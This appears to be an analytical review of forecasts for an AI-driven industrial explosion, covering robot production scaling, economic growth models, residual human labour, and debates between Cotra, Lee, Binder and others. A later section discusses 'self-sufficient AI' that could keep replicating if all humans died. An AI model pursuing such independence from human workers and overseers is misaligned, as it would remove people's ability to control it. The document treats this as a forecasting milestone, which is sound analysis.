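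This is plausible for a chip factory. If demand for AI chips far exceeds supply, an extra hour of production is worth much more than a technician's wage, so even an expensive installation could pay for itself quickly. In their debate, Lee questioned whether a chip factory would run any faster without its workers, since most routine tasks should already be automated. If it wouldn't, the owner would save only on wages. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories, which currently need skilled workers who are in short supply.

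Her argument is harder to extend to the mines, chemical plants and power stations that supply those factories. These sites are far more numerous, many have ordinary profit margins, and AI companies would have to buy a large part of heavy industry to automate them all directly. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of this work, so the cost of setting them up at each site matters again.

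A new company with automated factories could also drive older companies out of business without converting any of their machines. Binder expects investors to put a lot of money into such factories, and this competition could make the age of existing equipment matter much less in manufacturing. It would do little to speed up the automation of water networks or local power grids, because these are usually monopolies. Customers can't switch to a more automated competitor, and the owner may need a regulator's approval before charging them for the robots.

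## How many robots could be built, and how fast could output then grow?

The automated factories that Binder expects investors to fund would need robots, and so far manufacturers make very few general-purpose ones. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put the 2025 total at about 16,000 humanoids, compared with 570,000 robotic arms. They estimate that production could reach a few million humanoids a year within about three years if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Binder calculates that once machines build more machines, total physical output could double roughly every year, but only after a slower start lasting several years, and only if people reinvest nearly everything.

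### Robot production today

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Humanoid production is growing the fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure Denain and Rivière treat as highly speculative.

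Production in 2026 has roughly kept up with the trend. If output doubles every six months, makers should ship about 64,000 humanoids this year, about 21,000 of them in the first half. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' counts for that half, 19,100 and just over 22,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives a third count of nearly 25,000. Chinese industry bodies claim many more, and one of their reports, described in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), counts over 40,000 for China alone. The bodies may be using a broader definition of a humanoid, but a twofold disagreement about robots already shipped is a reason for caution about forecasts for 2030.

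### What factories managed in wartime

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to make much more of a complicated product. The table shows each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's, before and after the need arose.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
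| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range is partly a judgement, because it leaves out both the best result (rubber) and the worst (drones).

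They then suppose that capable robots arrive at the end of 2027 and that everyone wants them. They assume that makers would by then be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years, output would be 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

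### Factories and gears

Past growth rates don't show whether manufacturers could get the buildings and parts, so Denain and Rivière checked these separately. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory could realistically be built in six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and in two years or more in most Western countries. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also need 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories, a small workforce by the car industry's standards.

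Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers already make 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The limit on production is simple to calculate:

most robots possible = world output of the part ÷ number in each robot

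A fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that other users, such as makers of industrial arms, get none. Dexterous hands would add to the demand. If most makers copied Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

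Production of reducers can expand because making them doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making. Existing plans could quadruple production by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a 10-fold to 30-fold increase is plausible if there is a rush to build robots. Allowing for the time needed to build factories, they consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

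If output then doubled every year, an industry starting from the middle of the "clearly achievable" range would have built 100 million humanoids by the end of 2035, eight years after the shock. Starting from the middle of the plausible range, it would reach that total in early 2034. Both are faster than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects, though the calculation ignores robots that wear out.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and workers run everything. Capable robots could speed up growth by building factories and parts, but probably only after the first few waves of production. On the other hand, the scenario begins with a robot that can do most manual work, which no company has yet.

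### How fast can an economy copy itself?

Binder's forecast centers on robots that build more robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière mostly set aside. He calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

For example, an economy might have 100 identical machines, split evenly between machine-building and steelmaking. Each machine in steelmaking makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each one in machine-building turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. The economy therefore makes 500 tonnes of steel a year and uses all of it to build 50 new machines. If 10 machines wear out during the year, the stock grows by 40, or 40%. Moving 10 machines from steelmaking to machine-building would cut output to 40 new machines, because the 40 machines left in steelmaking would make only enough steel for that many.

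The same example shows why ordinary economies grow slowly. If 80 of the 100 machines made shoes, the other 20 could build only 10 new machines a year, just enough to replace the ones that wear out. A shortage of workers would also stop growth. If each machine needed an operator and there were only 100 people, nobody could run a 101st machine.

Robots would remove the second limit, but building them would slow growth. If every machine needs a robot that takes a tenth as much work and steel to make as the machine, the growth rate falls from 0.4 to about 0.35, and if the robot takes as much as the machine, the rate falls to 0.15. Running the machines for 24 hours a day instead of 12 would raise the original rate from 0.4 to 0.9, provided they still lasted as many years.

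*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 US industries. Every industry's product has to satisfy the same equation:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × equipment needed to make that output

Binder looks for the mix of industries that satisfies all the equations with the highest growth rate, g. With robots at $30,000 each and today's production methods, he gets 0.56 a year if owners use their equipment as much as they do now, and 0.79 if every plant runs round-the-clock shifts, as in a wartime emergency. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, which is 1.2 years at current use and just under 11 months at emergency use.

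These central rates leave out several things that would slow growth, which he then adds one after another.

| What the calculation includes | Current use: rate (doubling time) | Emergency use: rate (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Also construction delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
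| Also people consuming part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

Doubling every year is therefore close to the fastest growth possible with today's methods. Doubling every two or three years is more realistic if people keep some of the output for themselves, and even that would be about ten times faster than physical output grows now.

The method has a good record at ordinary growth rates. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it, predicted how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder notes that the prediction was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy of the late 1940s grew by a few per cent a year and kept its human workers, and no one has been able to test the method on an economy that grows by 75 per cent a year without them.

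Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that better use of known methods could raise the rate to between 1 and 2 a year, so that output doubles every four to eight months. Factories without people would need no offices or payroll departments. Owners could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because what a machine produces in the distant future matters little when the economy will soon be many times larger. Some old methods might return, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery. Using more labour to save on machinery makes sense when robots make labour cheap.

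Delays would take a bigger share of this faster growth. If new equipment takes a time d to start working, and a is the growth rate without any delay, then in a simple one-industry economy:

g = a × e^(−g × d)

A six-month construction delay cuts a growth rate of 0.79 to 0.59, a loss of a quarter. It cuts a rate of 2 to 1.13, a loss of more than 40 per cent, because a faster-growing economy expands more while each new factory is being built.

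### The slow first doubling

Today's economy resembles the one with too many machines making shoes. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services but little of the machinery it would need to grow at these rates. Binder uses a simple formula to estimate how long the change would take. Let Y be the output of the existing economy, and suppose investors put a share s of it each year into a separate automated sector. That sector has capital K and reinvests everything it makes, so each year

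K grows by gK + sY

Starting from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, that happens when K = vY. Putting this into the equation above, Y cancels out and the time to double is

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

In the United States, v is roughly 3. About 13 per cent of output already goes into buildings and equipment, including housing, which is a rough upper limit on s. With g at 0.56, gv/s is 0.56 × 3 ÷ 0.13, or 12.9. Adding 1 gives 13.9, whose natural logarithm is 2.63, and dividing that by g gives 4.7 years.

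| Share of output invested | g = 0.28 | g = 0.56 | g = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 7.2 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 15.9 years | 9.2 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.1% | 24.1 years | 13.3 years | 9.8 years |

If investment is 130 times smaller, the time needed less than triples, because most of the growth comes from compounding. If Binder is right about the growth rate g, a few enthusiastic investors could start an industrial explosion even if most owners ignored it. If the true rate is half his figure, the same small investment would take about 11 years longer.

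The formula wrongly treats all output, from haircuts to machine tools, as interchangeable. Binder therefore built a fuller model with 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it already has. In this model, consumption stays at today's level and the remaining output is invested in whatever speeds growth most. He measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

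| Energy output reaches | Current use of equipment | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new equipment starts work at once. A realistic average delay of four to six months would lengthen the first doubling at emergency use from 2.4 years to about four. With a one-year delay and investment capped at 30 per cent of output, it would take almost seven years.

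At emergency use, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots at work after about four years. Four years after the shock, makers would have built about 17 million humanoids on Denain and Rivière's plausible path, with one further doubling in 2031, and about 6 million on their "clearly achievable" path. Binder's build-out therefore requires production close to the more optimistic path, although simpler robots could do some of the work.

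The model measures time only from the point when machines can do every job in the economy, including the jobs in old plants. This assumption matters most for the emergency case, which saves almost two years by running existing equipment day and night, because the extra shifts have to be staffed. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. Otherwise, robots would have to work at stations designed for people, or owners would have to retrofit their machines, and the evidence so far suggests that both are slow.

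### Would converting car factories help?

Other forecasters start with existing factories. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that carmakers produce over 60 million cars a year, while the robot industry produces only hundreds of thousands of robots. He estimated that converted car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same mass of machinery. The arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots at 90 kilograms each.

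Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, described a similar scenario in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He suggested that a wealthy company with a superintelligent AI would buy car factories or partner with their owners. The converted plants would make mining robots, construction robots and autonomous vehicles as well as humanoids. At first the company would pay millions of people to do the physical work under the AI's direction.

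*How quickly could robots scale up*, a set of rough estimates posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that converted car plants might reach a billion robots a year in under five years. Output is now about 50,000 a year, so it would have to grow more than sevenfold every year. The fastest wartime growth in Denain and Rivière's table was 4.65-fold, for synthetic rubber, whose production started from almost nothing.

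Comparing weights also leaves out the shortage of parts. A billion basic humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current production. At 2 kilowatt-hours per robot, they would also need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, about what the world now makes in a year. That would be an enormous diversion from cars, but less of a problem than some readers of the post feared, one of whom suggested that a billion robots would need ten times the world's lithium output.

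Binder tested a more general version of the conversion idea, in which any of the roughly $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment could be torn down and the components used elsewhere. Even if nothing was lost in the process, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner. Most existing capital is in use making things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories.

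Converting car plants to make robots would take capacity from another industry that needs to expand. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, motor vehicles' share of output rises from 1.8 to 6.2 per cent in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Robot manufacturing itself is only 1.4 per cent of output, so getting robots sooner does little to speed up the expansion of power stations and steelworks, which takes longer.

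Converting car plants could still help Western countries build their first few million robots sooner. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, while a new factory usually takes two years or more. In China, where companies make nearly all of today's humanoids, building a new factory takes about as long as converting one. Arguments based on existing car plants are therefore reasonable forecasts of early robot production in the West, but they don't show that the whole economy would soon double every year.

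Shulman's wider argument relies on more than conversion. He accepts that equipment would cost far more per robot if production were rushed. A factory that owners normally pay off over ten years would have to pay for itself in one, which raises the capital cost about tenfold. He expects cheaper design, larger volumes and the end of most wages to offset this increase.

Binder's result also applies only to moving capital from one industry to another, not to running old machines for longer in the same job. In his model, running them for longer saves far more time than tearing them down. In the first few years of an industrial explosion, a retrofit that lets an old lathe run all night could be worth more than a plan to convert its factory to another use.

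### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and they estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. The estimate assumes that workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down. In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories, and the number of robots doubles about once a year at first. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) might double in days or weeks.

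Forethought reaches the one-year figure in two ways. US manufacturing produces about a dollar of value a year for every two dollars of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management might shorten this to a year or less. Alternatively, a $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but having to build new factories quickly would lengthen the doubling time to about a year.

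This agrees well with Binder's result, but the two estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Both estimates also depend on the ratio of US output to capital.

The tenfold gain from directing human workers looks too high, at least in the short term, because better-directed workers still need excavators, steel and electricity. In Binder's model, energy output takes almost five years to grow eightfold even with every job automated and every machine running around the clock. His evidence on firms also suggests a smaller gain. A plant near the top of its industry gets about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than an average one, and he assumes AI could capture only about a third of such differences. Forethought's threefold gain may partly reflect output per worker, which is higher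 where workers have more machinery.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of the growth rate. Suppose it takes three doublings of the number of robots. The first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. The total time approaches six years however many doublings follow, so this rule on its own leads to infinite output after six years. Growth must hit some limit before then, and they look to biology for one. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Kokotajlo argues similarly from grass, which he says doubles every few weeks. These examples show that physics allows fast copying, but an industrial system, unlike a rat, has to build power stations, and nobody knows how to design such a system to grow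 that fast.

### Chips, savings and customers

Output of advanced computer chips might be harder to double every year than output of steel, because making chips takes specialised equipment with long lead times. Binder doubts that this would hold back the whole economy, because chips are a small part of all physical capital and producers could start expanding earlier to allow for the delays. He hasn't studied the industry in detail, though, and the broad categories in his tables could hide a shortage of one specialised machine.

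The amount of computing that AI workers need is also very uncertain. Binder's central assumption is that one server can replace over a hundred workers, but the plausible range for the estimate behind it spans four orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, where AI workers need the most computing, a server would replace about one worker. Binder's table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33, lengthening the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder writes that such a rise would not change the growth rate significantly, but this is a large change, even though the economy would still grow very fast.

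Savings make an even bigger difference. People in the United States consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Economists often estimate how much people would choose to reinvest with a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ measures how much people discount the future, and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is 0.10 and η is 1.5, a possible growth rate of 0.59 becomes 0.33, close to the last row of Binder's table. A society that feared a catastrophe might discount the future more and invest less. Binder replies that competition would push investment up. If one of two equal countries reinvested everything and grew at 0.8 a year while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. This argument works well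 for military rivals but less well for a company whose shareholders want dividends.

Lack of demand could also limit growth, though this is a weak objection to the first few doublings and a much stronger one to the tenth. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. But at one doubling a year, the economy would reach ten times its present size in about three years and four months. After that, growth would depend on new kinds of consumption, arms races or projects that nobody has yet thought of. Investors who foresaw a glut might also stop building before it arrived.

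The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that a rich economy would find it very hard to sustain growth of even 3 per cent a year, and that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Binder's model would reach 30 times today's output after about five doublings. He thinks minerals would slow growth only slightly over the first few doublings, but agrees that oil would run short. In his model, an economy that burned no fossil fuels would grow at 0.45 a year with solar power and four hours of batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, instead of 0.79. Four hours of storage won't last through a winter night, so the solar figure is probably too high for today's technology.

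### Weak links

The economists Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti start from the idea that production depends on its weakest links. A very fast welding robot adds little if people can't inspect the welds as quickly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth in US businesses' productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) since 1950 came mostly from automating more tasks, rather than from doing already automated tasks faster. If machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks, productivity growth would have been 87 per cent lower.

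Task automation has been slow so far. In a presentation of this work, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the rate at about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, the same as Anthropic's figure for physical work. They used an AI research tool to make the estimate, which they plan to improve. Binder assumes that AGI would instead automate many kinds of task at once. He also argues that, for several doublings, people could do the few tasks that proved hard to automate.

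The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to change growth dramatically, because machines could then make more of themselves. Automating research alone might not be enough. Their finding supports the logic of Binder's model, but both apply only once machines can do all the work of production.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when the economy reaches full automation, which is Binder's starting point. His model assumes this has happened, then finds the investment plan that makes the economy grow fastest, as if one planner controlled every factory. The result is close to an upper limit for the production methods he considers. The model doesn't estimate the probability of full automation, a gap noted in the introduction to Moorhouse's interview. Binder writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that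 full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but says this is a claim about technology, not economics. His input-output tables can't settle it because they contain no information about what robots can do.

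## How much human work would remain, and could it fall to nothing?

Binder's model assumes full automation, but nearly all of today's machines leave part of the job to people. Binder argues that if automation stopped at 95 per cent of the work, output could still grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people freed from the automated tasks could do the rest. He expects that by then someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks.

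### One task in 20

The limit comes from a simple division:

largest possible output ÷ today's output = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

A human share of 5 per cent of the work allows 20-fold growth, and 1 per cent allows 100-fold, provided that the shares measure working time rather than the number of tasks. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the 20-fold limit in about four years and four months. Binder applies the same reasoning to construction in *The AI industrial explosion part 5*. If machines cut the labour needed to a tenth, today's workforce could build ten times as much.

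Workers from other industries could raise the limit. In Sartor and colleagues' US data, about 20 million of 125 million workers are in production, construction, mining, installation and repair. If another 20 million joined them, the limit would double to 40-fold, which would allow one more year of growth at that pace. Binder expects newcomers directed by AI to be productive at unfamiliar manual work with little training. He suggests plugging in cables in the dark may be one of the last physical jobs at which people keep an advantage.

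Once everyone available is busy, output can double again only if the share of work left to people halves. An economy that doubles every year would therefore have to automate half of its remaining human work every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate is about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, which would allow output to grow by only about 2 per cent a year. Binder has reasons to expect much faster progress, since a far larger industry and a vast number of AI workers would be trying to automate what remained. But the tasks left at that point would be the ones they had already failed to automate for four years.

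Such tasks would be the economy's weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate two futures in which weak links hold output back. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the economy, likewise accepts on his blog, Cold Takes, that people would slow things down a lot if they kept more than a small, limited set of tasks.

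These results are compatible with Binder's arithmetic. He starts with a sudden jump to 95 per cent automation, which leaves room for several doublings before the weak links matter. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over tasks gradually, so the remaining human work holds back output throughout.

A weak link could in theory stay human forever. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an essential physical task in a world where total computing power has a fixed ceiling. People keep doing part of the task if

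computing needed to replace one worker × number of workers on the task > all the computing there will ever be

This result is sound, but its importance depends on how many workers each server can replace. Replacing 100 million workers would take a million servers if each replaces 100 workers, as Binder roughly assumes, but 100 million servers if each replaces only one. A million servers would be easy to supply and 100 million would be very hard, yet both figures are within the range of uncertainty about how much computing AI workers would need.

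### When the leftover work is scattered

Lee doubts that the remaining workers could be pooled so easily. In his debate with Cotra, he pointed out that people mine, log, climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99 per cent of such a job, but someone has to be there for the other 1 per cent. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, that person has to be at the mine.

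Suppose there are 1,000 sites, each with four people on duty day and night. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time employees, so the sites employ 16,800 people. Machines then take over 95 per cent of the work at each site, leaving one two-hour job for a person every ten hours.

| How people do the remaining work | Employees needed | Output the original workforce could support |
|---|---|---|
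| With no travel and no waiting | 840 | 20 times as much |
| Travelling between sites, an hour's drive each way | 1,680 | 10 times as much |
| One person always at each site | 4,200 | 4 times as much |

If the drive took four hours each way, travelling would save nothing over keeping someone at the site. Teleoperation wouldn't help much either, because an AI able to do any remote job would already be controlling the robots, and only the work they physically can't do would remain.

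The loss depends on the size of the site. A factory with 100 people on duty would still need five, all of them busy, and would get the full 20-fold gain. A remote pumping station with one attendant would still need that person, who would spend 95 per cent of the shift waiting. Lee's objection is therefore strong for mines, power lines and water networks, but weak for the large new factories that drive most of Binder's growth.

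Binder could also answer that if machines had taken most other jobs, paying someone to sit idle beside a pump would cost the economy very little. That would work for the first few doublings, provided enough people agreed to live near the mines.

Scattered work matters more for the total number of people. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra asked whether a few thousand people directed by AI, alongside millions of robots, might be enough to do the leftover physical jobs in a society run by AI. Lee suggested tens of millions of people, although he later said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

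### An economy that could lose everyone

An economy 20 times the size of today's could still collapse within weeks if its few remaining workers disappeared. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone that rules this out. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, with the chips, robots and industry already in place, even if every person suddenly died.

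To survive, AI systems would have to keep repairing their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They might multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would need more hardware, which means mining quartz, refining it into silicon, making chips and building power stations. To continue for centuries, they would also have to find substitutes for resources that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

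The milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. A very capable AI would not meet it if people still maintained all the power stations and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because a forecast that includes installation reveals any disagreement about how soon companies would automate.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds for any industry, using farming as her main example. Today's farms would produce nothing if every person stopped work, because tractors and combine harvesters don't plant and harvest entirely on their own. Farms would also lose well over 90 per cent of their output if people worked without the machines. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the output requires both people and machines.

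| Threshold | Definition | A farm that now harvests 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something | Without people, it harvests 1 tonne |
| Parity | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people | Without people, it harvests 10 tonnes; without machines, 8 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | Without people, it harvests 101 tonnes |

The tonnages are invented, but they show how low the first two thresholds can be. This farm passes parity even though it would lose nine-tenths of its harvest without its workers. Supremacy is much harder to reach. Cotra's example is chess, where pairing a person with a computer adds nothing, and a computer alone wins more games for the same money.

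A barely self-sufficient AI would be roughly at adequacy in one industry, the one that makes and powers AI. If people still did one task in 20, Binder's economy would be 20 times larger than today's, but it might not have reached even adequacy, because those remaining tasks could include something that every factory needs. Very fast growth could therefore come years before self-sufficiency.

The thresholds are hard to observe from outside because, as Cotra notes, nobody would hand a whole field over to machines as soon as the machines could just barely run it. She applies this to AI research. She thought that agents left entirely to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn that they could already keep going, if poorly.

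### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and could come much sooner. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thinks that, perhaps within another year or two, such AI could control enough robots to make its own chips, do the repairs and gather the raw materials. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects automated research to produce AI that learns new skills from far less data. The remaining work would then mainly be making enough robots and putting them to use.

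Lee compares robots with Waymo's driving software, which he says handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. He expects robots to follow a similar course, and allows another 10 to 20 years after the first fully capable prototype for manufacturing and installation. Brooks also argues from his experience in robotics, writing that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

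The length of that second stage can be checked separately from the first. Denain and Rivière's estimates implied that building 100 million humanoids would take six to eight years, so Cotra's year or two would be too short if AI needs anything like that many. Her forecast could still be right if a few million robots were enough, or if specialised machines did most of the work.

Cotra also considers a route that doesn't need robots. A superintelligent AI might direct people and machines in laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological, self-replicating devices, which could become the new industrial base. Lee concedes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades to develop. No one has good evidence about how long such research would take, so studying robots can't fully resolve the difference between their forecasts.

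### The missing knowledge in a chip factory

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. This is tacit knowledge, which workers use but nobody has written down. In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in 1966 as "We know more than we can tell".

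Cotra answered that companies would train AI on this tacit knowledge before it was lost, because replacing a specialist in Taiwan is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Binder adds in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* that office work depends on tacit knowledge too, so an AI that could do every remote job would already be good at acquiring it. Once one copy had learned a skill, every other copy could have it. He also suspects that much less of this knowledge is missing from the world's text and video than people assume.

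In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough for an AI to invent hardware that works on the first try. Cotra's argument can hold even if the first try fails, as long as each try is quick. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to manufacture. If an AI had to finish a batch before it could correct each mistake, ten corrections in a row would take two and a half years. Measurements between steps would reveal many mistakes sooner, and a factory could test several changes at once, so the delay might be much shorter for ordinary faults.

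JSR's distillation column partly supports Cotra's view, because its AI learned in a simulator to do what experienced staff had done by judgement. But the engineers could build that simulator because they understood the column's physics. A chip factory has many more processes, and engineers may not know why some of its settings work.

Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than the future Cotra describes, because everyone leaves without warning. In Cotra's scenario, AI has been running parts of the factory for years, recording what the specialists do and taking over their work as it learns. Lee acknowledged this possibility but questioned how much of the information the AI would have. His scenario is a fair test for an AI that lost its human workers suddenly and early, but it is much less convincing as a test after a decade of gradual automation.

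### Every part of every part

A self-sufficient AI also needs a closed supply chain, where machines make every input without human work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the central loop, in which robots would mine raw materials, transport them, and build and run chip factories. The new chips would train better AI, which would design better robots to build more factories.

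Human work would be hard to eliminate entirely because there are so many suppliers. Globaia, an online atlas of AI's physical supply chain, maps 109 stages at 394 sites. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If each stage independently had a 99 per cent chance of being able to run without people, the chance that all 109 could do so would be only about one in three.

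The stages aren't really independent, which helps Cotra's case. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, asked who would bother to automate thousands of obscure components. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do most of this work, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from broad training. If one kind of robot could learn most factory jobs, a single breakthrough would automate many stages at once. But a shared weakness, such as poor handling of flexible cables, would also affect many stages at once.

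A surviving AI population could also skip some of the 109 stages. It would not need this year's fastest chips, and older designs are easier to make. It could run for a while on stockpiles, or take spare parts from idle machines while it solved a problem. Production would only have to continue somehow, so an inventory of today's industry probably overstates what it would need.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the AI systems in use. No one has measured the number, and it depends on who is counted. The count would include the technicians in a chip factory and the crews at its power station. Cotra suggested asking how many people could die without affecting the AI. By that test, the count should also include the farmers who feed those technicians, at least until machines replace them. She would like researchers to map how many people, machines and power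 stations are involved and track how the number of people falls.

### Learning on the job, and lasting long enough

Cotra's answers on tacit knowledge and supply chains assume that future AI will learn unfamiliar physical jobs quickly. Reed (2026) disputes part of this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. An AI might become an outstanding AI researcher and still have no experience of tuning a furnace. It would then have to practise on real furnaces, or on simulations accurate enough to replace them.

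Figure's robots could do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, but Unitree's factory robots still needed retraining for every new task. Cotra's forecast requires robots that can start a job nobody has taught them and improve without help.

The robots' bodies matter as well. A population of robots can maintain itself only if

work a robot does in its lifetime > work needed to repair and replace it, including its parts and materials

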